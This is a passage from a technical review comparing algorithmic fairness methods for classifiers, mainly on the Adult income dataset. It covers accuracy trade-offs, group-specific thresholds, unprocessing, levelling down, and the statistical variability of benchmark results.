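| Disparate impact remover | 79% | 0.80 | 8% | 2 |
| Reweighing, by resampling | 77% | 0.79 | 8% | 2 |
| Covariance constraint, near zero | 76% | 0.95 | 26% | 1 |
| Reject option classification | 76% | 0.95 | 37% | 2 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 75% | 0.89 | 24% | 3 |

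Six of the methods have gaps of 1 to 3 points, so their accuracies can be roughly compared. Exponentiated gradient was the most accurate of the six, at 80%. The covariance constraint with a limit on the loss reached 82%, but it left a gap of 5 points, so its accuracy doesn't belong in the same ranking.

The six methods did not all use the same information. Islam and colleagues changed only each person's sex and measured how many predictions changed. The share was 16% under exponentiated gradient, 7% under reject option classification, and practically zero under the other four, which are attribute-blind in this sense. Part of exponentiated gradient's lead may therefore come from using information about sex.

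All six results are poor in absolute terms. By Kamiran and Calders's formula, randomly changing women's low-income predictions to high-income until the gap fell to 2 points would leave this logistic regression about 80% accurate. Exponentiated gradient matches that accuracy, and the other five methods do worse. Optimised pre-processing is no more accurate than predicting low income for everyone.

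Some of these methods have done better in other studies. Boubekraoui and colleagues got 81.7% accuracy from exponentiated gradient with a parity gap of 1.8 points, and Zafar and colleagues' curves reach near-parity with at least 79% accuracy. Settings probably explain some of the difference. Islam and colleagues mostly used the values recommended in each method's paper or code, and ran the disparate impact remover only at full repair.

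A classifier can also lose accuracy by predicting high income for far too many or too few people, whether or not it treats men and women equally. Reweighing keeps the share of high earners in the training data at 24.8%, yet the classifier trained on the resampled data predicted high income for only 8% of people and found 21% of the high earners. The gap between men's and women's positive rates is small partly because so few people get a positive prediction. Reject option classification predicted high income for 37% of people.

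### Is post-processing less accurate?

Islam and colleagues conclude that post-processing balances accuracy and fairness worse than pre-processing and in-processing. They report that its accuracy is on average 2–5% lower than that of the other methods with the same fairness target.

Their Adult figures barely support this finding for demographic parity. Reject option classification was the only post-processing method that targeted parity, and its 76% is within a point of the average for the six pre- and in-processing versions in the main comparison with the same target. The other two post-processing methods are designed to equalise error rates, and both change decisions at random. One uses only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, and the other overrides a random subset of them. None of the three sets a separate threshold for each group to minimise the loss of accuracy, so the finding is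 little evidence about group-specific thresholds.

The same study measured how much time each method added to logistic regression, using up to 31,000 people from Adult and an ordinary laptop processor. Post-processing added little time, however many attributes the data had. Reweighing and the disparate impact remover were about as fast, but the time for optimised pre-processing rose steeply as the number of attributes grew from 2 to 10.

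Post-processing was also less affected by errors in the training data. The researchers swapped, distorted or deleted values in COMPAS for half of the black defendants and a tenth of the others. Most pre- and in-processing methods lost 5–10% of their accuracy. Distorted attributes hardly affected the fairness of the post-processing methods, which don't use the attributes directly. Missing values for race or the label did affect these methods, and lowered their accuracy by 2–5%.

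Finally, the researchers paired each pre- and post-processing method with five kinds of classifier on the Adult dataset. Pre-processing results varied considerably with the classifier, while post-processing results changed little. A good result for a pre-processing method with one classifier is therefore weak evidence of how well the method will do with another.

### How often does any method help?

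Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that devised the bias score, ran a larger comparison in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They counted 17 methods, some of which are the same method with a different fairness target. The list includes reweighing, the disparate impact remover, learned fair representations, optimised pre-processing, the prejudice remover and reject option classification.

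The researchers used five datasets and eight tasks, where a task is a dataset paired with one sensitive attribute. Two of the tasks used the Adult dataset, one with sex as the sensitive attribute and the other with race. They ran each method with logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. One method couldn't run on two of the tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, model and task. They repeated each combination on 50 random splits, using 70% of the data for training.

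The results are discouraging at first sight:

- Performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 measures such as accuracy, precision and recall.
- Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, averaged over four measures.
- Both got worse in 25% of cases.
- The best method beat the others in only 30% of cases.

These percentages cover four fairness measures, so they don't mean that methods fail at their own goal half the time. The measures are the parity gap, the equal-opportunity gap, a measure based on equalised odds, and the difference in error rates between groups. A method that closes the parity gap but widens the equal-opportunity gap scores one success and one failure. This is common on Adult because base rates differ so much between groups. The share of cases with an improvement ranged from 24% to 59%, depending on the measure.

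Performance fell significantly and with a large effect in 42% of cases, but "large" here means at least 0.8 times the standard deviation between runs. In Han and colleagues' ten runs, the accuracy of the unconstrained network on Adult had a standard deviation of 0.34 points. With that much variation, a drop of 0.3 points would count as large, though few users would give up parity to avoid it.

To judge trade-offs, Chen and colleagues used a baseline called Fairea, which replaces a random share of a trained classifier's predictions with the most common label. On Adult, that label is "low income". For the network with 85.35% accuracy and a 16.67-point gap, replacing half the predictions would lower accuracy to about 80.3% and the gap to 8.3 points. Replacing all of them would give 75.2% accuracy and no gap. A method has a "good" trade-off if it lies above the line joining these points.

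Fairea's baseline is a very low standard on Adult. It loses about 0.61 points of accuracy for each point of the gap it closes, whereas flipping only women's low predictions at random loses about 0.23. A method can therefore do much worse than those random flips and still count as good. Reweighing is an example, since its 77% accuracy in the Adult table is above the baseline's roughly 76% for that logistic regression at the same gap.

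### Penalties for neural networks

Han and colleagues tested only in-processing methods in their benchmark, FFB, but they completed 45,079 training runs, which took 14,428 GPU hours. On tabular data such as Adult, every method used the same prepared data and the same network, with two layers of 256 neurons. This removes most of the differences in data preparation and base classifier that make separate papers hard to compare.

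The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) penalty gave the best trade-off overall. Like Liu and colleagues' penalty, it uses kernels to compare people's predictions, and it measures how strongly those predictions depend on the sensitive attribute. Its advantage was clearest on tabular data and smaller on images. Few earlier papers had included it as a baseline, so many newer methods were presented as improvements without being compared with one of the strongest older ones.

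The researchers trained each method at many penalty strengths, 15 of them for HSIC. A stronger penalty generally gave a smaller gap, so users can choose a trade-off by trying several strengths. The exception was adversarial debiasing, which penalises a network when a second network can guess people's sex from its predictions. Its results showed no clear relation to the penalty strength.

Fairness also fluctuated more than accuracy during training on tabular data, so the measured gap can depend on when training stops. The researchers reduced the step size in stages and stopped training once it was very small, which gave more stable results. Stopping each method at its best moment would favour the methods that fluctuate most.

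FFB plots the trade-offs on Adult but doesn't list accuracies at matched gaps in a table. Its results can be used to rank penalties for one kind of network, but they can't be added to the table from Islam and colleagues. The percentages from Chen and colleagues can't be added either, because they show how often changes were significant across datasets.

### The same method can come first or last

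*ABCFair*, the benchmark that included the school data with two sets of labels, also tested its ten methods on five tasks from the American Community Survey. It averaged results over five random splits and compared how well each method could perform within a fixed limit on unfairness. This is fairer than comparing the best single results, because a method can't rank higher just by leaving a larger gap.

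Its limits restrict how far any group's positive rate may be from the overall rate, as a proportion of the overall rate, so they are not parity gaps in percentage points. If 30% of all people get a positive prediction, a limit of 0.10 allows each group a rate between 27% and 33%. If 10% do, the same limit allows only 9% to 11%.

The detailed results concern public health insurance coverage, with sex, age and race as sensitive attributes. In one version, the researchers checked each attribute separately and counted only the largest violation. Without any fairness method, accuracy was 78.8%. Only exponentiated gradient and group-specific thresholds met the stricter limits.

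| Limit on the violation | Exponentiated gradient | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.30 | 72.3% | 78.3% |
| 0.50 | 72.3% | 78.9% |

Under demographic parity, most of the other methods also reached 78% to 79% accuracy at the loosest limit. Threshold adjustment lost only 1.3 points of accuracy at the strictest limit. Exponentiated gradient did far worse, and its result at 0.10 was unstable, with a standard error of 7.5 points.

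When *ABCFair* measured performance by AUC instead, the order reversed. The unconstrained network had an AUC of 81.2%, and several in-processing methods stayed close to that, even under limits on the difference in average scores. Threshold adjustment reached about 70%, and exponentiated gradient reached at most 71%.

These two methods have a low AUC because they return decisions instead of scores. Everyone with the same decision is tied, so the AUC of a yes-or-no classifier equals its balanced accuracy. Anyone who only needs decisions can ignore the low AUC, and the classifier behind the thresholds still has its original scores.

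In the benchmark, pre-processing methods also had trouble reaching very small violations, even at their strongest settings. Learned fair representations sometimes reached them, but with an AUC of only 63%. These results agree with the tests on Adult in which changing the training data removed only part of the gap in the predictions.

### Two errors that distort comparisons

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that two common mistakes have made group-specific thresholds look worse than they are.

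A comparison can mislead when the methods start from unequal base models. Suppose a new training method produces a fair classifier with 82% accuracy, while applying thresholds to an older logistic regression gives 80% at the same level of fairness. The new method may have handled the constraint better, or it may have used a stronger base learner whose scores would have given 83% at that level of fairness with the right thresholds.

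Comparisons can also mislead when they hold methods to unequal levels of strictness. Most training methods leave some unfairness, while researchers usually set thresholds to remove all of it. Each further gain in fairness tends to reduce accuracy more than the last, so threshold adjustment loses extra accuracy by meeting the stricter standard. Cruz and Hardt blame the available software for this. Exact equality of error rates has a simple solution, but popular packages lacked an efficient way to allow some difference between groups.

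One method for equalised odds chooses a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each group. It minimises total errors while ensuring that no two groups differ by more than a chosen amount r in either rate. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves in seconds.

Allowing some difference between the groups also reduces the need for random decisions about people in the group with better scores. In one example from the paper, allowing a difference of 5 points removed that need.

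### How unprocessing works

To compare base models on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt take a classifier trained with a fairness method and choose the group-specific thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, with no limit on unfairness. This reverses post-processing, and they call it unprocessing. It measures how accurate predictions from the classifier's scores could be without a fairness constraint.

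The ten people from the threshold example show how it works. Their original scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for the men, and 0.8, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2 for the women. Suppose a fairness method has lowered every man's score by 0.15 and raised every woman's by 0.15:

- Men: 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.25
- Women: 0.95, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35

At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier accepts three men and three women. A large enough labelled validation set would show that the most accurate thresholds are 0.35 for men and 0.65 for women. With these thresholds, it accepts four men and two women, exactly as the original classifier did. Unprocessing can undo the fairness method here because the method only shifted the scores.

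A fairness method can also change how people are ranked within a group, for example by giving less weight to an attribute that predicts income well. No pair of thresholds can restore the original ranking, so the unprocessed classifier is less accurate than an ordinary one. This means the method lost information as well as shifting decisions.

Unprocessing should barely change an ordinary classifier. If its scores are accurate within each group, the most accurate threshold is 0.5 for every group. In the paper's charts, unconstrained models did stay in about the same place, while constrained ones moved toward them, into the region of high accuracy and high unfairness.

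### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested the idea on five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, including ACSIncome, with race, divided into four groups, as the sensitive attribute. The datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. Cruz and Hardt split each into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

The comparison covered four learners (gradient boosting, a random forest, a neural network and logistic regression) and five fairness methods. Learned fair representations and the correlation remover, which both change the attributes before training, worked with all four learners, as did exponentiated gradient. Grid search worked with three and FairGBM with one. Including the four learners without a fairness method, this made 20 combinations. Training each one 50 times with randomly chosen settings gave 1,000 models per dataset.

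The comparison then had four steps:

1. Unprocess all 1,000 models on the validation data.
2. Select the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Fit group-specific thresholds to that model's scores for every permitted difference, in steps of 1 point.
4. Compare the results on the test data with the 1,000 original models.

On every dataset, adjusting thresholds on the single selected model matched or beat all the other methods at every level of unfairness, within 95% confidence intervals. A repeat of the experiment included only black and white people, which should have made things easier for the training methods because they had fewer constraints to satisfy. Another test used a survey of medical spending with 49,075 people, and thresholds matched or beat the other methods there too, though with wide confidence intervals. In total, the 11 experiments covered 11,000 models.

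The selected model was always a form of gradient boosting. For ACSIncome and health insurance coverage it was ordinary gradient boosting, for commuting time and employment it used the correlation remover, and for moving house it came from grid search. The experiment shows that adjusting thresholds on the most accurate scores, whatever their source, can produce any trade-off that the other models offered. It doesn't show that fairness methods are useless during training, because some of the selected models used them.

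Fairness methods had the best score three times out of five, but this could be due to chance. Only 50 of the 300 boosting models on each dataset were ordinary ones, so if all six kinds scored equally well, an ordinary model would come first one time in six.

Among the methods that act during training, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best, each beating the other on some datasets. The two pre-processing methods gave poor trade-offs throughout. Learned fair representations could reach high fairness, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

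### Training time

Cruz and Hardt ran every model on one processor core and measured the total time to train and evaluate it. With gradient boosting as the base model, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as plain boosting. Depending on the dataset, exponentiated gradient and grid search took between ten and a hundred times as long. FairGBM added relatively little time, and the pre-processing methods took longer than plain boosting but stayed within the same order of magnitude.

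Threshold adjustment added little running time, most of it spent computing the classifier's scores for the people used to fit the thresholds. The difference in running time between it and exponentiated gradient grows when a user wants to compare several trade-offs, because each new limit on the demographic parity gap requires another full run of exponentiated gradient but only a few more seconds of fitting thresholds.

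The whole study used 20,526 hours of processor time, or about two weeks on a 64-core machine. Half the models finished within 10.3 minutes, but the average was 112 minutes because a few methods were so slow. The researchers suggest that this extra computation may be why some fairness methods had slightly higher test accuracy than plain boosting. Giving each method the same amount of time instead of the same number of attempts would probably favour threshold adjustment even more.

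### Does the result hold for demographic parity on Adult?

The experiment equalised error rates across racial groups on Adult's successors, rather than positive rates between men and women on Adult itself. It also left out reweighing and Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint. Applying the thresholds requires knowing each person's group at the time of decision, so part of their success may come from information that an attribute-blind method doesn't have.

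The proofs that group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to reach demographic parity assume perfectly accurate scores, which no real classifier has. For equalised odds, Cruz and Hardt rely on an earlier theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro that thresholds on nearly optimal scores give a nearly optimal result.

A short argument gives a similar guarantee for demographic parity. Let p be a person's true chance of high income given all the attributes, including sex, and s the classifier's estimate of it. Accepting the person changes the expected number of correct predictions by 2p − 1, but the classifier puts this at 2s − 1. Now compare the fitted thresholds with the best possible rule at the same gap. Judged by the estimates, the thresholds are at least as good, because they are the best rule for those estimates. Any real disadvantage must therefore come from people on whom the two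 rules disagree, and for each of them the estimate is wrong by at most 2 × |s − p|. So:

accuracy lost compared with the best possible rule ≤ 2 × (average of |s − p| over everyone)

If the scores are off by 1 point on average, no rule that uses the same attributes can beat thresholds by more than 2 points of accuracy on a large population. This includes reweighing, the covariance constraint and exponentiated gradient. The gap is usually much smaller, because thresholds and the competing rule agree about most people.

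It also suggests selecting the model by the average squared error of its scores instead of by accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each score lies, but on Adult, parity can move the women's threshold to around 0.3. A model chosen for accuracy could have poor scores there without anyone noticing.

Direct tests of thresholds for demographic parity mostly agree with the theory. In *ABCFair*, thresholds lost the least accuracy at the strictest limits. On Adult, Zafar and colleagues found them marginally better than a constrained logistic regression that could also use sex. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, thresholds sometimes made more errors than exponentiated gradient, but the thresholds aimed at full parity, while exponentiated gradient was allowed some disparity. Cruz and Hardt criticise this kind of unequal strictness. Inaccurate scores could also have contributed to the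 extra errors.

Fitting thresholds to a model's own training data can widen the gap between groups, as it did for the random forest in Narla's 2026 test on school performance. Cruz and Hardt fitted their thresholds on validation data throughout, and their conclusion depends on this.

The other comes from Sakata and Fukuchi, who found that group-specific thresholds reached better trade-offs on their specially trained features than on ordinary ones. This would be impossible if the ordinary scores were already perfectly accurate given all the available attributes, so the networks in their tests must have had room for improvement. Changing the training can therefore still be worthwhile when scores are far from optimal. Such scores are more likely with images or small datasets than with boosted trees on a million census rows, and Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

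An organisation that may not use a person's sex when making a decision cannot set group-specific thresholds, so their accuracy is only an upper bound on what it can achieve. The closest attribute-blind equivalent is the bias score, which tended to beat the covariance constraint on Adult. None of the large benchmarks here included the bias score, so we do not know how it compares with reweighing, exponentiated gradient without sex as an input, and HSIC at the same demographic parity gap.

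## What else changes when positive rates are made equal?

Two methods with the same accuracy and parity gap can still differ in which high earners they classify correctly, how many people they classify as high earners, and whose classifications they change.

### Equal opportunity can get worse

*When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on Adult in which a neural network trained only for accuracy correctly identified 65% of high-earning men and 57% of high-earning women. It misclassified 11% of low-earning men and 2% of low-earning women as high earners. The "before" columns below show these rates applied to 1,000 men and 1,000 women with Adult's base rates.

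The "after" columns are a constructed example in which both positive rates are 17.9%. To reach that rate, 100 men lose a positive prediction and 96 women gain one. The example assumes that 55 of those men and 24 of those women are high earners. The share of high earners is lower among the women because their threshold has to move further from 0.5.

| | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after |
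|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners accepted | 203 | 148 | 65 | 89 |
| High earners rejected | 109 | 164 | 49 | 25 |
| Low earners accepted | 76 | 31 | 18 | 90 |
| Low earners rejected | 612 | 657 | 868 | 796 |
| Positive rate | 27.9% | 17.9% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| High earners recognised | 65% | 47% | 57% | 78% |
| Positive predictions that are right | 73% | 83% | 78% | 50% |

Making positive rates equal removes the demographic parity gap and lowers accuracy by only 2.2 points. But the equal-opportunity gap grows from 8 points in men's favour to 31 points in women's favour, and positive predictions become much less reliable for women than for men.

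Most of this is due to the difference in base rates. Each sex receives 179 positive predictions, but 312 men and 114 women are high earners. Even a classifier that ranked everyone perfectly would therefore identify only 57% of the high-earning men, compared with all of the high-earning women.

The first changes narrow the gap in true positive rates. If the changes came in the same proportions throughout, the classifier would satisfy equal opportunity after about a fifth of them, and the rest would open a gap in the other direction.

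A classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but only if it makes many more false positive predictions for women than for men. Suppose it correctly identifies 57% of high earners of each sex, which is 178 per 1,000 men and 65 per 1,000 women. To equalise the positive rates, it has to misclassify 113 more low earners as high earners per 1,000 women than per 1,000 men.

Liu and colleagues measured both gaps on Adult for several ways of training a neural network. The figures are averages over ten data splits, and the gaps are in percentage points.

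| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.52 | 8.43 |
| Penalty on the difference in average scores | 82.4% | 1.29 | 20.15 |
| Penalty on differences in internal features | 81.9% | 2.47 | 17.53 |
| HSIC penalty | 82.9% | 2.66 | 18.47 |
| Mutual information penalty | 81.8% | 0.71 | 12.45 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.3% | 2.42 | 2.27 |
| Post-processing for equal error rates | 80.3% | 5.75 | 2.12 |

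The first four penalties nearly achieved parity but made the equal-opportunity gap larger than it was without any fairness method. Post-processing kept the equal-opportunity gap small but left more of the parity gap. Only the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, Liu and colleagues' own method, brought both gaps below 3 points.

That result needs confirmation because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In a supplementary table, the ratio of positive rates for the Cauchy-Schwarz models averages 97.75%. At that ratio, the gap between the rates can't exceed 2.25 points, and with positive rates near 20% it would be under half a point, but the other table reports a gap of 2.42 points. The two tables probably describe models with different settings.

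The conflict also depends on the sensitive attribute. When Liu and colleagues used race instead of sex on Adult, all five penalties reduced both gaps. The equal-opportunity gap started at 9.25 points and fell by at least 64%.

### Promoting women or demoting men

Demographic parity requires the two groups' positive rates to match but doesn't set the level. In Krco and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset, three methods with similar accuracy reached very different positive rates.

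| Method | Men's positive rate | Women's positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
| Learned fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% | 81.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% | 83.2% |
| Reject option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% | 82.3% |

Learned fair representations doubled the women's rate. Reject option classification left the women's rate unchanged and removed positive predictions from two-thirds of the men who had them. The same method can also move rates in different directions. In the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, reject option classification also came close to parity on Adult, but by predicting high income for 37% of people.

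Group sizes help explain why the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues changed some men's predictions to negative and some women's to positive on Adult, but only changed positive predictions to negative on the bank data. The favoured group in the bank data, the youngest and oldest customers, has only 1,978 members, so changing one prediction in that group moves its positive rate about 20 times as much as a single change moves the other group's. In Adult, women are the smaller group and have the lower positive rate, so changing a woman's prediction to positive narrows the gap more than changing a man's to negative.

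*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticises methods that achieve equality by "levelling down", which means making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Its main example is a cancer screening system that misses more cases among black patients than among white patients. Developers can narrow the gap by flagging more black patients as high risk, until the false alarms become unacceptable. The only way to close any remaining gap is then to miss more cancers among white patients.

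They trace the problem to the usual goal of equalising a rate while keeping as much accuracy as possible. Changing uncertain predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. When they ran the Fairlearn toolkit's introductory example on Adult, with somewhat deeper decision trees, enforcing parity raised the women's positive rate and lowered the men's. Researchers often report only the difference between groups, which hides such losses.

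Mittelstadt and colleagues make four objections to levelling down:

- It harms people unnecessarily where the thing being equalised is valuable in itself, such as a correct diagnosis.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the groups and can stigmatise people and weaken solidarity.
- It wastes an opportunity to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, which is the purpose of equality law.
- Most theories of distributive justice reject it, because they also care how well off people are and not only how equal they are.

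They compare it to Jackson, Mississippi, closing its public swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them. The Supreme Court let the closure stand in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). It left Black and white residents equally without public pools, but it hardly treated them with equal respect.

The objection is weaker when the good is scarce. If a bank has a fixed number of loans, a woman can gain one only if someone else loses one. A man's loss then makes her gain possible, so it doesn't meet Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition of levelling down. They also accept that levelling down may be justified to remove an entrenched advantage. Their example is college athletics, where few colleges could afford to fund every programme as generously as the most prestigious men's teams.

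Temporarily denying everyone a benefit can also serve as protest. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and campaigners for same-sex marriage saw this as support.

Avoiding demotions lowers accuracy. In the confusion table above, raising the women's rate to the men's original 27.9% would take 196 more positive predictions per 1,000 women. Only 49 of those 1,000 women are high earners without a positive prediction, so at least 147 of the new predictions would be wrong. Overall accuracy would fall by at least 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 when the men's rate also changes. A wrong positive prediction doesn't always benefit the person who gets it, for instance if it leads to a loan they can't repay.

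Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality constraints with minimum rates that every group must reach. This prevents needless demotions, but it doesn't guarantee parity. With a minimum positive rate of 17.9%, the women in the example would reach the same rate as before, while the men would stay at 27.9%. The ratio would be 64%, still below the 80% required by the four-fifths rule.

By this definition, the Fairlearn result on Adult is not a clear case of levelling down, because women gained positive predictions as men lost them. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that such results leave the question open. The reject option result of Krco and colleagues is a much clearer case, because men lost positive predictions and women gained none.

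### Which people get a different decision?

Krco and colleagues also compared whose predictions each method changed, using five methods aimed at parity on five datasets. They measured the overlap as the number of people whose predictions every method changed, divided by the number whose predictions at least one method changed. If two methods each change ten people's predictions and five of those people are the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%. Across the five methods, the overlap was below 9% on every dataset.

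The 9% overlap somewhat exaggerates how much the methods disagree. One unusual method can lower the overlap for all five, and on Adult exponentiated gradient changed more than twice as many predictions as group-specific thresholds did. Even if the largest set of people with changed predictions had contained all the smaller sets, the overlap would have been only about 45%. The methods also differed in accuracy on Adult, where exponentiated gradient reached just 77%. But these differences can't account for an overlap as low as 9%.

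The methods disagree partly because some promote women and others demote men. A method that changes only men's predictions affects none of the women another method promotes. Other differences are harder to justify. On Adult, more than 37% of the changes under exponentiated gradient and 15% of those under learned fair representations worked against parity by demoting women or promoting men. Krco and colleagues suggest that some of these may be side effects of larger changes that keep the model accurate.

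Running the same method again can also affect different people. The table shows the results of ten runs on Adult, as shares of everyone in the test data.

| Method | Predictions changed in an average run | Predictions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reject option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Learned fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
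| Exponentiated gradient | 18.9% | 0.06% |

The two post-processing methods were almost perfectly stable because they start from the same finished classifier and adjust its decisions by a fixed rule. The other methods train a new model in each run. Exponentiated gradient also draws a classifier at random for each decision, which probably explains why almost no one had their prediction changed in every run.

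Some of this instability is unrelated to fairness, since two networks trained on the same data can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals. Most of the methods mainly changed predictions the original network was unsure about, where such disagreement is most likely. Krco and colleagues argue that choosing one model without looking at whom it affects is itself unfair, because when a man loses a positive prediction, the only explanation may be the choice of software or a random seed. The stability of group-specific thresholds helps anyone who has to explain individual decisions, although the explanation would have to mention the person's sex.

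### Gaps within combined groups

Equal positive rates for men and women, and for black and white people, don't imply equal rates for each combination of sex and race. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and a classifier gives positive predictions to 30 white men, 10 white women, 10 black men and 30 black women. Men, women, black people and white people all have a positive rate of 20%, but white men are three times as likely as white women to get a positive prediction.

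When Zafar and colleagues constrained sex and race together on Adult, the positive rates became nearly equal across the sexes and across most racial groups. They plotted the rates for each sex and each race separately, so their plots would not have shown a pattern like the one in the example.

Krco and colleagues divided the Adult test data into ten age groups and calculated the ratio of women's to men's positive rates in each. Over the whole population, the ratio was above 90% for every method with a reported overall figure, but among people under 26 it was consistently below 50%. Reject option classification did slightly better than the rest in that age group.

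The ratio may make this failure look larger than it is. If few people under 26 earn more than $50,000, both positive rates will be low, and a small gap between them can produce a low ratio. The result still shows that a constraint on the whole population can be met mainly by changing predictions for older people.

Researchers can add a constraint for every combination of attributes, as Agarwal and colleagues did for sex and race, but each added attribute makes the groups smaller. Dividing the high-earning women in the Adult dataset by race and age soon leaves groups too small to estimate a rate reliably.

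### Pursuing several criteria at once

If parity alone makes other measures worse, one can constrain those measures too. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, do this by post-processing a trained classifier's scores. Their method uses each person's group to make decisions.

It starts from the fact that all the common measures follow from a group's base rate b and the shares of its high and low earners who are accepted, t and f (the true and false positive rates). These give the positive rate, b·t + (1 − b)·f, and also:

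- precision = b·t / positive rate
- false omission rate = b·(1 − t) / (1 − positive rate)

The false omission rate is the share of high earners among the people rejected.

The method finds which pairs of t and f each group's scores can achieve. It then looks for the most accurate choice of pairs that keeps the groups within a set distance of each other on every constrained measure. Limits on t, f and the positive rate are linear, so standard software handles them easily. Precision and the false omission rate are fractions, so the method tries a range of values shared by all groups and solves a linear programme for each.

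Finally, it mixes threshold decisions with random ones to reach the chosen pair, much as Hardt and colleagues did for equalised odds.

When base rates differ, a classifier that recognises any high earners can't exactly satisfy equal precision, equal positive rates and equal opportunity together. Precision times the positive rate equals b·t, the base rate times the share of high earners recognised, so two groups with the same precision and positive rate must also have the same b·t. On Adult, the classifier would have to recognise high-earning women 2.7 times as often as high-earning men, but equal opportunity requires the two rates to be equal. Jiang and Dobriban therefore allow small differences.

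The method was tested on ACSIncome with five groups, and the results are averages over 50 random splits. The table shows accuracy and the largest difference between any two groups on each measure, in percentage points. The parity-only method is Xian and Zhao's post-processing method. In the third row, differences on the first four measures are limited to 5 points. In the last row, differences in the true positive rate, precision and the false omission rate are limited to 10 points.

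| Criteria enforced | Accuracy | Positive rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
| Parity only | 78% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 35 | 15 |
| First four measures | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| Three other measures | 57% | 48 | 11 | 57 | 11 | 11 |

Enforcing demographic parity alone lowered accuracy by only 1 point. It also brought the true positive rates closer together, which most of the penalties on Adult did not do, but it widened the differences in precision and false omission rates. Enforcing four criteria at once lowered accuracy by 10 points and nearly tripled the difference in false omission rates.

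One way to meet those four limits is to accept very few people. Positive rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are then all close to zero, so they can't differ much between groups. Nearly everyone is rejected, so each group's false omission rate approaches its base rate. The 23-point difference in the third row fits this pattern.

Jiang and Dobriban also used the test labels to calculate the best possible result from the same scores. Its accuracy was also 69%, so the loss doesn't seem to come from a weakness in the method. With the second set of criteria, the best possible result had an accuracy of 57%, again the same as the method. Its positive rates differed by 48 points between groups, almost twice as much as with no fairness method.

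## How far can results on Adult be trusted, and do they carry over?

Running the same fairness method on a different random split of Adult can noticeably change the result. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared four methods on ten splits of about 30,000 people, each time training on two-thirds and testing on the rest. Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint was potentially the best choice for balancing accuracy against the ratio of women's to men's positive rates. But its ratio had a large standard deviation across the splits, so testing it on a single split could have made it rank too high or too low. Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results from several splits.

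Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) suggest in *FairPrep* that much of this variation came from untuned models. They found that the code behind the comparison tuned the fairness methods but left the underlying classifiers at their default settings. It also chose the fairness methods' settings by their results on the test data, which makes a method look better than it would be on new people.

To test their explanation, Schelter and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees 1,344 times, with and without tuning, and combined them with several pre- and post-processing methods. In many cases, tuning raised accuracy and made the fairness results less variable. However, they ran this experiment on the German credit data, which covers only 1,000 people. Each test set had 200 people, about 60 of them from the smaller sex group, so changing one decision in that group moved its positive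 rate by more than 1.5 points, whether or not the model was tuned.

One experiment on Adult examined the rows with missing values. In these rows, 14% of people are high earners, compared with 24% in the complete rows, and country of origin is missing four times as often for non-white people. Filling in the missing values and keeping the rows did not significantly change the ratio of positive rates between racial groups. Dropping the rows, as many researchers do, therefore seems to be a minor problem for parity by race, but the experiment did not cover sex.

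### How large does a difference have to be?

The ten runs by Han and colleagues give a rough measure of how much results on Adult vary from run to run. Their unconstrained network had a standard deviation of 0.34 points in accuracy and 0.69 points in the parity gap between men and women. If each test set held 30% of the people, choosing them at random would by itself produce standard deviations of about 0.25 and 0.5 points, so much of the variation comes from the limited size of the test set.

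A common rule of thumb treats a difference as real if it is more than twice its standard error. For two methods with the same standard deviation and n runs each, that gives:

smallest meaningful difference ≈ 2 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

The table applies this to the network's results, in percentage points.

| Measure | Standard deviation | Needed with one run each | Needed with ten runs each |
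|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Parity gap | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Ratio of positive rates | 2.62 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 2.88 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

These figures are only a guide. Testing both methods on the same splits cancels some of the noise, so smaller differences can be meaningful. But a constrained model may vary more than an unconstrained one, as the one with the covariance constraint did.

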